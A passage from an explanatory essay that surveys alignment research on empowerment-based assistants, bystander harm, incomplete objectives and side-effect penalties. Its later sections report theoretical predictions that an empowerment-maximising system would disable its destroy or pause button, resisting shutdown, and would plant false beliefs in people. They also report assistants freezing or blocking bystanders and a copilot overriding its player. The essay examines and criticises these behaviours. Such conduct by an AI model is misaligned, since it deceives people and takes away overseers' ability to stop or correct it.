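In the kidney and food data, people mostly favoured the same things and differed mainly in how strongly they favoured them. Population-level knowledge should work well there, since most ways of combining such preferences would lead to similar choices. But the food study had only 19 participants, all connected with the charity that distributes the food.

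Community Alignment is the dataset most relevant to chatbots. It contains more than 200,000 comparisons of model answers by over 3,000 people in five countries, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used the 2,387 people who answered at least 20 questions. Their preferences differed in direction, so an answer that pleased some of them was worse for others. This is stronger evidence against relying on a single average than the invented examples, because it comes from real choices.

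The size of the disagreement is less certain. With 57 choices per person, some apparent differences could be estimation errors. Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated how much each person's participation would help or harm everyone else, once from each half of that person's data. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.90 for the kidney data, but only 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for Moral Machine, which is close to no relationship.

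Even a perfect estimate of the average would not protect everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared RLHF on Community Alignment with a policy that maximised estimated total utility. Under both, some people did worse than if the model had picked between the two answers at random. A rule that guaranteed each person a minimum welfare prevented this but lowered the average. Applying that rule required knowing what each of the 2,387 people preferred.

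## Helping people pursue whatever goals they have

A ramp into the library helps a wheelchair user whether she wants to borrow a novel, use a computer or get out of the rain. Some AI researchers want to build assistants that help in the same way, without knowing or guessing people's goals. Such goal-agnostic systems rely on structural knowledge and need some way to measure whether people can do more than before.

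### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind, called empowerment, in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can influence future states. Its unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose a man has to leave a hallway by one of four doors, each leading to a different room. Anyone who later finds him can tell which door he chose, so his choice can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about where he ends up. If two of the doors lead to the same room, he can reach only three rooms and has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If a caretaker locks every door but one, the man has 0 bits, even if the open door leads to the room he wanted.

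Unreliable actions carry less information. Suppose a lift has two buttons and goes to the wrong floor one time in ten. If the man presses each button half the time, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about where he will end up. Seeing which button he presses leaves about 0.47 bits, because the lift might still go to the wrong floor. His empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

If A is a person's action and S is a later state, A carries I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A) bits of information about S, where H measures uncertainty. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) that any pattern of actions could produce, so it depends on what the person could do rather than what they usually do.

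### Training a helper

In *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained AI helpers to increase a person's empowerment. The helper learns by trial and error to maximise an ordinary reward plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight, c. The ordinary reward covers things that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions.

In their illustration, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to guess her goal might open door B by mistake. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two would not increase her empowerment, because one is too small for her and the other leads to the same place as C.

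In their first test, Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped on a grid by blocks too heavy for her to move. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see her goal. The researchers compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the helper has a list of candidate goals and revises their probabilities after each of the person's moves. The results below are from 100 trials in which she started in the centre of the grid with a block on every side.

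| Helper | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the helper guessed wrong and pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. She then stood waiting beside it, so the helper learned nothing more about her goal. The empowerment helper would move such a block, because that gives her another place to go. But this helper took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, accurate list of possible goals. The test also suits empowerment unusually well, because a trapped person needs the way cleared whatever her goal is.

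Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the computer instead tried ten random sequences of actions from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time on average with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier, rating it 6.4 out of 7 on average, against 5.55 for the ordinary copilot. They reported feeling more in control with it too, but that difference could be due to chance, given how many questions the survey asked.

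This is a large improvement, and it involved real people. But neither copilot was fully goal-agnostic, because training also rewarded both for landing in the right place, although they couldn't see where that was. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. That makes sense, since a lander can go almost anywhere until it lands.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) give a more serious example of the same problem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Having a child limits where a family can travel on holiday, but we wouldn't want an AI assistant to stop people from having children. People often want things that rule out other options, so an assistant that tries to keep their options open will sometimes get in their way.

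### Learning from what people actually do

A measure of empowerment based on random actions includes many futures that nobody would choose. Myers and colleagues developed a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) that partly avoids this problem. It uses effective empowerment, which is the information that a person's actual actions carry about later states. Those states may be one or many steps away, and nearer ones count more.

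To estimate this, ESR trains a neural network on records of what the person did and what happened afterwards. The network learns to tell real pairs of an action and a later state from mismatched pairs, which is much easier than predicting every possible future. It can then estimate how much more likely a state is after one action than on average over the person's actions. The helper's reward is the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a soup is twice as likely to get finished after the cook adds an onion as it is on average. If she adds the onion and the soup gets finished, the helper earns log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The helper therefore does best by increasing how much the cook's actions affect what happens later.

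The helper never guesses what the cook wants, but ESR still uses more information about her than a plan of the kitchen would provide, because her behaviour determines which futures count and reflects what she wants. Oddly, under ESR a person who always does the same thing in a given situation has an effective empowerment of 0 there, however many options she has, because her actions carry no information.

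Myers and colleagues repeated the block test with up to ten blocks. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than AvE but ended up doing about as well. With more blocks, ESR did much better, while AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. They also tried both methods in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. A model trained to imitate human players played the human's part. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

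| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Coordination Ring, the ESR helper learned to wait until the cook put an onion in an empty pot and then to add another to it, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed her lead without inferring what she was making. ESR had the highest score in every kitchen, but it was compared with a weak form of value learning. This was reward inference, which estimates what the cook wants from her behaviour. It hardly beat a random helper in two of the kitchens and did much worse than one in the third. A better form of value learning might have beaten ESR.

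Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well people do by their own standards. They assume that:

- a person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states of the world;
- she can eventually reach any state;
- she chooses better actions more often, to a degree set by β, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

If the helper looks far enough ahead, then √E ≤ (β/e) × J. Here E is effective empowerment, e is about 2.72, and J is the reward the person gets, averaged over everything she might want. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward, although raising E does not always raise J. The average can cover a population of people who want different things, so the theorem applies to collective welfare as well as to a single user.

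The first assumption serves much the same purpose as Lerner's assumption that every matching of utility functions to people is equally likely. It is harder to defend, because we know a great deal about what people want. Hardly anyone wants soup on the floor, for example, but under a uniform distribution that state is as likely to be valuable as soup in a bowl.

### Empowerment and language models

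*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write code. The model gets no feedback from programmers. It estimates which of its actions would let a person solve more tasks more quickly, and learns to choose those. In one experiment, another language model, Gemma-3-27B, simulated the programmer on coding problems from LiveCodeBench. Gemma solved more of them on the first attempt with the trained assistant.

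Programming suits this method because code either passes its tests or fails them, which makes it clear whether a task has been solved. It would be harder to measure how many more things a person can do after asking a chatbot for advice about her divorce.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied how people use AI assistants in real life, but did not train a model to maximise empowerment. It concludes that these conversations carry a meaningful risk of disempowering people, and that training a model for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their empowerment in the long term. This is a good reason to care about what people can do as well as how they rate an answer. But the paper also suggests, as one remedy, a personalised model that remembers a user's values. If that is right, an assistant may sometimes need to know a person's values to empower her.

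### Bystanders

A helper that empowers one person can make life harder for others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving her colleagues nowhere to meet. The assistant can do this without intending to or knowing anything about the colleagues' plans.

Yang and colleagues measure the harm by adding up a bystander's effective empowerment over time, once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant, which acts at random in their experiments. They count the bystander as disempowered by the trained assistant if the total is lower with it than with the reference assistant.

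Yang and colleagues tested this on 5 × 5 grids containing walls, movable boxes, an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and bystander each took the shortest route to a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability and counted how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

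| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from off the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The harm was common under both objectives, with rates from 27 to 96 per cent. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user didn't need to reach the corner.

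The two objectives gave similar rates when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but very different ones when it could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated her movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The empowerment calculation assumes that she moves at random, so it already accounts for her getting in the way. The 27 per cent may still look better than it should, because a random assistant with the same abilities would presumably also freeze her sometimes and so be easy to beat. The rates also count slight and severe losses of empowerment equally.

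An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. She also earned more reward for reaching her goals, but the user earned less. The assistant had to know what actions the bystander could take, which would be difficult with many bystanders. Somebody also had to decide that the two people should count equally.

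### Combining people's power

A simple sum also doesn't account for how power is distributed. It is the same whether two people have 1 bit each or one has 2 bits and the other has none. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a score that is higher when the two people have equal power. They derive most of its form from axioms, one of which requires the score to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one.

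The method starts with each person's capability to reach each possible goal. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which a nurse is at home. The system has no information about which goals anyone has, so it uses a list broad enough that every possible state satisfies at least one. For each goal, it predicts how the nurse would act if she had that goal. Her capability, C, is the probability that she would achieve it, multiplied by a factor γ for each step she has to wait. If γ = 0.9 and she is certain to get home in two steps, C = 0.9² = 0.81.

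Individual power combines these capabilities:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. If the nurse can choose between two goals and is sure to achieve whichever she picks, her power is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Suppose instead that she can choose which of two coins to toss, and that each of the four possible results satisfies a different goal. She has a 1/2 chance of achieving any goal she tries for, so her power is log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. Without the exponent, her power would be 1 bit in both cases, so squaring makes the system prefer options people can rely on.

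Aggregate power then combines everyone's individual power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the score penalises inequality. The earlier paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) suggests setting ξ to 1. If one person has 2 bits of power and another has 0, the score is then −log₂(1/4 + 1) ≈ −0.32, while if each has 1 bit, it is −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0. The unequal arrangement would score below 0 however much power the first person gained, because the second person alone contributes 1 to the sum inside the logarithm.

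That protection weakens as the group grows. Suppose everyone has 1 bit, and the system takes away one person's only bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people can make up for this if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ = 1, this rules out trades that benefit only one other person, but in a town of 1,000 people, the score would rise if one resident lost all choice and each of the others gained just 0.0015 bits. To prevent any such trade there, ξ would have to be about 10. Choosing ξ is therefore an ethical judgment, which the axioms don't settle, about how far a majority may gain at one person's expense.

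Because every capability lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by enjoying things more intensely, as Sen's pleasure-wizard does under utilitarianism. For the same reason, the score can't reflect that something matters more to one person than to another.

Finally, the system combines these scores over time and across possible futures, penalizing uneven power and uncertainty. It usually chooses actions that score well, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the score may leave out something important.

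### What such a system would do

A system that maximised empowerment in the 2005 sense would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes when they have more options, and calculate that the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably people choose.

With ζ = 2 and β = 3, the highest-scoring menu has 19 options. A person choosing from it would pick the one she wanted only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a menu of five, but the longer menu scores higher because she could reach more goals. Favouring it is reasonable if she is equally likely to want any of the 19 options, but not if nearly everyone wants one of the same five.

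The system would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces her capability by 1 per cent. If the system obeys immediately, her capability is 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89. If it asks her to confirm and starts again whenever her two answers differ, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation would lower it slightly, because she would wait longer and have another chance to make a mistake. Heitzig and Potham also find that the system would commit in advance to responding to orders predictably, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

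They also expect it to divide resources equally, unless each extra unit adds much more power than the one before. Lerner based a similar conclusion on the planner's ignorance, but here it follows from the penalty on inequality, so the system wouldn't abandon equal shares merely because it found someone who gets far more pleasure from resources than others do. It could also take account of Sen's point that some people need more resources to do the same things, because its model of the world would include things like wheelchairs and steps.

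A less welcome prediction is that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if these would let them achieve more than true ones would. For example, it could tell each neighbour who wants a street lamp that the plan will fail without their full pledge, whether or not that is true. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this by penalising any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts.

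The system would also tend to prevent people from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It would usually, but not always, let them pause it. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system leaves her pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven, and it disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to use it.

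The machine in Russell's assistance games has a reason to accept being switched off, because it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence of what she wants. A goal-agnostic system doesn't treat the decision this way, so it lacks that reason. Heitzig and Potham reply that it would resist only when resisting increased people's aggregate power, so its resistance may not be undesirable. This is not very reassuring, because people would most need to switch the system off when its estimate of their power was wrong.

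These results are all theoretical. Heitzig and Potham proved the results about menus, confirmation, commitments and buttons in toy models with one person and a few possible actions. They offer the predictions about equal division and false beliefs as hypotheses, without formal analysis. A real system would need a reliable model of how people with any given goal behave, including their habits, mistakes and social norms. Building it would require a lot of information about people, even if none of it concerned any particular person's goals.

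### Which goals to count

The most important objection concerns the list of goals. If a person can choose any of 1,024 wallpapers, she has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of power, but if she can choose between two cancer treatments, she has only 1 bit. A system that could offer her only one of these choices would offer the wallpaper, because that choice gives her more power.

The penalty on inequality makes this worse. A woman who can choose from 1,024 wallpapers but has no say in her treatment would count as one of the most powerful people in town, so the system would attend to almost everybody else first.

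Heitzig and Potham recognise part of this problem, noting that a list may divide some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But somebody still has to decide how finely the system's model distinguishes between states. If there are 1,024 wallpapers to choose from, a wallpapered room can be in 1,024 different states if the model records which wallpaper it has, but only one if the model records just whether it has wallpaper.

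Giving goals different weights could address this, but it requires knowing how much the two choices matter to people, which a goal-agnostic system was supposed to do without. For the choices to be equally valuable, each treatment would have to count for as much as 512 wallpapers, and we can't get that number from facts about wallpaper or oncology.

The objection doesn't affect every decision. If one policy lets a person achieve everything another does and more, it scores higher under any positive weights. A ramp into the library is like this, provided nobody loses anything because of it, and so are treatments that restore a person's strength or sight. But if the town has to choose between the library, the pool and the late bus, the system needs weights to rank them, because each would let residents do things the others wouldn't.

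Heitzig and Potham propose a middle course, in which the system could weight each goal by the probability that a person has it, rather than equally, and update the probabilities as it observes her. They don't explain where the initial probabilities would come from. But they expect the list of goals to come from statistical data on human goals rather than data on individuals, and the same data could presumably supply the probabilities.

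This would solve the problem of counting variations. If a tenth of people care most about which treatment they get and the rest about which wallpaper they have, the wallpapers share a total weight of 0.9 whether there are 1,024 of them or a million. Suppose the town can pay for a choice of wallpapers or a choice of two treatments, but not both, and everyone gets the same version of the other. If preferences divide evenly within each group, offering the full range of wallpapers gives 95 per cent of people what they care about most, while offering a second treatment does so for only about 10 per cent.

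The town would therefore still choose the wallpapers. Under this rule, it would choose the second treatment only if about two thirds of people cared most about their treatment. The probabilities measure how common a goal is, not how much is at stake for the people who have it. To correct this, the system would need information about how strongly people feel and a way to compare their feelings, as would a system that maximised their average utility.

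Updating the probabilities for each person brings the system even closer to value learning. Heitzig and Potham accept this and say designers could place a system anywhere between pure empowerment and pure assistance by changing how quickly it learns and forgets people's goals. They have not tested these intermediate systems.

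## Avoiding harm to things the system was not told about

Every list of goods or goals leaves something out, so a system that improves what is on its list can still lower collective welfare. For example, a planning system that scores residents' health and income, but not their quiet, could send lorries past their bedrooms all night without lowering its score. Some AI researchers conclude that a powerful system must know a great deal about what people value before it can safely provide even one simple benefit.

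### The wish that goes wrong

The best-known argument for this conclusion is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He asks you to imagine that you use a wheelchair and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You have a device called an Outcome Pump, which makes the outcomes you choose more likely. It can't take instructions in English, so you show it a photo of your mother and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

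You could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall out of a window and break her neck. The device also has a button for users who regret the outcome, and it is set to make any future in which someone presses that button very unlikely. In the story, a burning beam crushes you before you can reach the button, which satisfies that setting as well as a good outcome would.

Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because you want much more for your mother than distance. You want her alive, uninjured and not traumatised, and you would rather the family dog survived too. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

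The risk of such harm depends on how many plans the system compares. Suppose a system scores plans by how far they move your mother, and one possible plan in a million moves her a long way by killing her. A system that compares ten random plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. A system that compares ten million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it scores highest. Yudkowsky allows for this by excluding genies "that aren't very powerful or intelligent" from his conclusion.

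Even for powerful systems, the argument does not show that they need knowledge about particular people. Almost anyone would want the mother alive and unhurt, so a system could know this without knowing anything about her or her child. Nearly everyone shares most of the values the Outcome Pump lacks, though people would disagree on a few of Yudkowsky's other questions, such as whether a convicted murderer's life counts for less than the mother's.

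Yudkowsky explains in a 2024 note that his argument is about what a system would have to value, not what it could understand or predict. The argument therefore does not depend on whether language models already understand common values.

### When a score leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a formal version of this worry. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The designers give the system an objective that includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and the system maximizes it.

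Suppose a town has 300 to spend on health, income support and quiet. If it spends h, i and q on them, total welfare is √h + √i + √q. The planner's score leaves out √q.

| Stage | Health | Income | Quiet | Planner's score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 200 | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| Halfway | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| End | 150 | 150 | 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The planner's first cuts to spending on quiet help residents, because the town was spending too much on it. After the halfway point, each further cut harms residents more than it helps them. Once spending on quiet falls below about 22, residents are worse off than when the planner started, even though its score has risen throughout.

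Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If any money were left for quiet, the planner could raise its score by moving a little of it to health, so it would not yet have settled. This happens even though the score doesn't penalize quiet.

The damage can be much worse if quiet can fall below the level it would have with no spending. Suppose the town can sell permits for lorries to drive past houses at night, and every 1 it raises this way lowers residents' welfare by 1. If the town sold permits worth 100 and spent the money on health and income, the planner's score would rise to 28.3, but total welfare would fall to −71.7.

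In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses like this have no limit under a condition called compactness. Roughly, the condition means that for any level of welfare, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If it holds, pursuing any incomplete objective eventually pushes welfare down to any level we name, as long as the omitted attributes can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, there is no such guarantee. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each further increase in an attribute adds less welfare relative to its cost.

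They illustrate the result with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they can include only two of these in its objective. Whichever two they choose, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

### How general the theorem is

The example is invented, and according to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one concern about the paper was whether its results apply to current real-world settings. Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. When they trained systems against a simplified reward model, real performance rose and then fell. The pattern is therefore not limited to the invented example, though this finding doesn't show how often it occurs outside the laboratory.

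Neth also has two objections to the theorem itself. One is that it guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose the town had started out spending 280 on quiet and only 10 each on health and income. Total welfare would have been 23.1, so even a planner that ended up spending nothing on quiet would have raised it to 24.5.

The other objection is that compactness can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. But an incomplete objective can do harm even with such a limit. In the table, total welfare can't fall below 0, and the planner still leaves the town worse off.

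Neth proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, pursuing the incomplete objective will eventually make things worse than doing nothing. The town in the table meets it because the town starts at 28.3 and can't exceed 24.5 without spending on quiet, but the town that starts at 23.1 does not.

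This is a better test for real decisions because it requires only ranking outcomes, not measuring how good each one is. For example, people can decide that a town with no quiet at all would be worse than the present one, however much it spent on clinics, without calculating the value of quiet.

Neth points out that an attribute can also be one person's well-being. The objective may therefore leave out a person, such as a resident who never answers surveys, or the bystander who loses power when an assistant helps somebody else. If the objective doesn't depend on that person's well-being, the planner has the same reason to take resources away from them as it had to take resources away from maintaining quiet.

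### Limiting side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest preventing the system from changing anything its objective leaves out. If every omitted attribute stays constant, a suitable score rises only when total welfare rises. In the example, the planner would have to leave 200 for quiet. That would prevent the fall to 24.5 but also rule out the best outcome, 30, which requires taking some money from quiet.

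It is also hard for a planner to hold the level of quiet constant if nobody has told it about quiet. Researchers have therefore tried to limit a system's overall effects on the world by subtracting a penalty for side effects from its ordinary reward. They must choose a baseline to compare the world with and a way to measure how far the world has moved from it. None of the best-known penalties requires information about what people prefer.

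Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how easily the system can still reach other states of the world. The reachability of state s from state x is

R(x; s) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to s, E is an average over chance events, and the maximum is over everything the system could do. As in Heitzig and Potham's measure of capability, γ discounts each step of delay. If the system can never reach the state, its reachability is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, compared with the baseline, over all states.

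Suppose a library robot has to shelve a book without knocking over a vase. This world has four states, because the book is either on the shelf or not, and the vase is either intact or broken. With γ = 1, shelving the book carries no penalty, because the robot can take the book down again. Breaking the vase makes both states with an intact vase permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5, even if nobody has told the robot that people like vases.

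Choosing a baseline turned out to be difficult. If the robot compares the present with the world's starting state, it gets a penalty when a librarian eats her lunch, because it can no longer reach a state where the lunch is uneaten. That gives it a reason to stop her from eating.

The robot could instead compare the present with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start. Suppose it earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. When γ is below 1, the states with a broken vase are now a few steps further away than they would have been if the robot had done nothing, so it pays a small penalty for as long as the vase is safe. Once it has its reward, it does best to put the vase back on the belt and end the penalty.

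The "stepwise" baseline in the paper's title compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. Krakovna and colleagues tested several combinations of baselines and penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Combining the stepwise baseline with relative reachability avoided the bad incentives that simpler designs produced. But the stepwise baseline works only where doing nothing is safe. If the system is driving the town's late bus, doing nothing for a moment means letting go of the wheel, and almost any action looks harmless by comparison.

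Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed, replaces states with a set of extra goals. Before each action, the system estimates how well it could achieve each goal after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference, in either direction.

Suppose a robot could achieve three goals to degrees of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 if it did nothing. If knocking over a bookcase would reduce the first to 0.2, the penalty is 0.6/3 = 0.2. If taking the master key would raise the three to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, the penalty is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3 = 0.3. Taking the key therefore carries a larger penalty than knocking over the bookcase. The penalty is designed this way because a system with a faulty objective is more dangerous when it has more power, but it also discourages the system from acquiring power that it would use well.

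In the gridworld tests, even randomly generated goals made the system more cautious. This is striking because a random goal contains no information about what anyone wants, so the system became more cautious without learning preferences. A plausible explanation is that breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once.

The future-tasks method, which Krakovna and others proposed in 2020, rewards a system for remaining able to carry out other tasks it might receive later. The baseline is again a default course of action, such as doing nothing, and the system gets no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The robot therefore gains nothing by stopping the librarian from eating her lunch, since she would have eaten it under the baseline. In gridworlds, the method avoided this kind of interference and prevented side effects better than a penalty on irreversible actions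 alone. The proof that it avoids interference covers only worlds without chance events, and somebody still has to choose the possible tasks and their weights. Many trivial tasks could outweigh an important one, as with the wallpapers and cancer treatments.

These experiments date from around 2020 or earlier and used worlds far simpler than a town. They show that the penalties can work as intended, but not that the penalties would restrain a capable system with access to money and the internet.

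All three methods also give the lorries little or no penalty, even though the residents lose a night's sleep. A night of noise doesn't stop the system from making the next night quiet, and it makes little difference to what the system itself can do. Heitzig and Potham identify the underlying problem, which is that reachability and attainable utility both measure what the system's actions rule out for the system itself. Their 2026 measure of human power combines the two ideas but applies them to what people can do. It could register lost sleep if its model of human behaviour accounted for tired people achieving less.

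### Whether harm can be judged without human values

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed an impact penalty with Levinstein in 2017, later argued that such methods can't do without human values. He considers Yudkowsky's task of having a powerful AI put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without causing a disaster. Some researchers hope to build a system that can do this safely and add human values afterwards.

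Armstrong replies that a powerful system can't avoid affecting the world, so it needs some way to tell which effects matter. Suppose its work shifts the Earth's balance slightly and will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass it displaces, this effect is far larger than killing every human being, but we don't want the system to kill everybody to prevent it. We also don't care that the system will slightly change the weather, or which strangers meet and have children, although both changes could be enormous by a physical measure. Armstrong concludes that human values define "large" and "dangerous", and that a system has to learn those values to be safe.

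Adam Shimi had separated the problem of making a system do what its designers intend from the problem of deciding what they should intend. He accepted part of Armstrong's argument, conceding that he had assumed some knowledge of human preferences because he cared only about systems that could do the sort of things people might want. But he distinguished broad human preferences, which are close to common sense, from the exact preferences of particular people. A system might need only the broad ones to avoid causing harm.

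Another participant in the discussion illustrated the difference with two personal assistants. One is asked to help where it can, to avoid anything its employer would consider catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. The other is asked to write down all its employer's preferences as a formula and to choose whatever maximises it, however strange the situation. The first assistant can manage with common sense, some observation and a few questions, but the second needs to get nearly everything right, because any mistake in the formula affects every choice it makes.

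Armstrong objected that even a cautious assistant has to weigh benefits against harms, so it must know about both. The assistant might also do nothing at all, because almost every useful act has some drawback. It could reduce that risk by asking questions, but not when it has to act quickly, such as when running an electricity grid. Yudkowsky's problem also recurs if the assistant checks millions of plans against its rough idea of what people accept, because it will tend to find some that pass the check but that everyone would reject.

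Armstrong is right that no purely physical measure of impact is enough, and the orbits example is convincing. But Shimi's distinction matters more for whether a system needs knowledge about individuals. A system can learn from almost any large body of evidence about human life that people want to stay alive and sleep at night. It would need more detailed information where a side effect harms only some people. For example, a nurse on night shifts needs quiet at noon, and a rule based on when most people sleep would not protect her. The system could infer that she needs quiet then from her shift pattern, without any information about what she values.

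A system can use common sense to rule out demolishing somebody's house to make room for the library, the pool or the late bus. Common sense doesn't rank those three options, so the system can leave that choice to the residents.

### Limited tools and open-ended optimisers

AlphaFold only predicts protein structures, and people do everything else. It can't divert money from noise reduction to protein research, however much the research would benefit. Other limited tools act directly but have only a few options, such as a program that sets the timing of traffic lights. Yudkowsky's argument has little force against either kind, because the options they search don't include the dangerous plans. People can still choose harmful plans that use what these tools produce.

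In the budget example, a limit helps even though the objective is incomplete. Suppose the planner can take no more than 20 from quiet. Starting from 50, 50 and 200, it would move to 60, 60 and 180, and total welfare would rise from 28.3 to 28.9. If the town had started at the ideal division of 100 each, the planner would move to 110, 110 and 80, and welfare would fall by less than 0.1. The limit keeps the loss small, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner will do good.

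Choosing a safe limit requires some knowledge of what matters. Taking 20 from the budget for quiet is harmless here, but the same cut to a small budget for dialysis might not be. A town could get this information more easily by asking doctors and engineers than by learning every resident's preferences.

An open-ended optimiser has no such limit. It can look for new sources of money, make plans that run for years, and use means that its designers never considered. The arguments of Yudkowsky and of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply to such a system, even when its goal is as generic as better health. A penalty on side effects would help, but the system would search just as hard for plans whose harms the penalty doesn't measure.

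Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the objective as the system works. At each stage, people identify the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to their cost. The system then trades those two against each other and leaves everything else unchanged. In the example, it would move money from quiet to health and income until each had 100. They prove that this process reaches the best possible outcome under certain conditions, including diminishing returns.

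But somebody has to report at every stage how much each attribute matters, so the system is still learning people's values, one stage at a time. Neth observes that people who could measure every attribute that well would hardly need an incomplete objective. He prefers a less demanding method, in which people stop the system when things start to get worse and then look for a better objective. They only have to know whether life is improving overall, not how much each attribute is worth.

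Even that can be difficult, because harm may appear years after the decision that caused it, and unrelated events can also make life better or worse. The system also has to let people stop it. In the town, the clinics would improve and incomes would rise while the nights slowly got louder, and the planner's own figures would show no reason to stop. The council would find out about the noise only if it measured it or listened to residents who complained.

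## Instructing a model to do what is best for humanity

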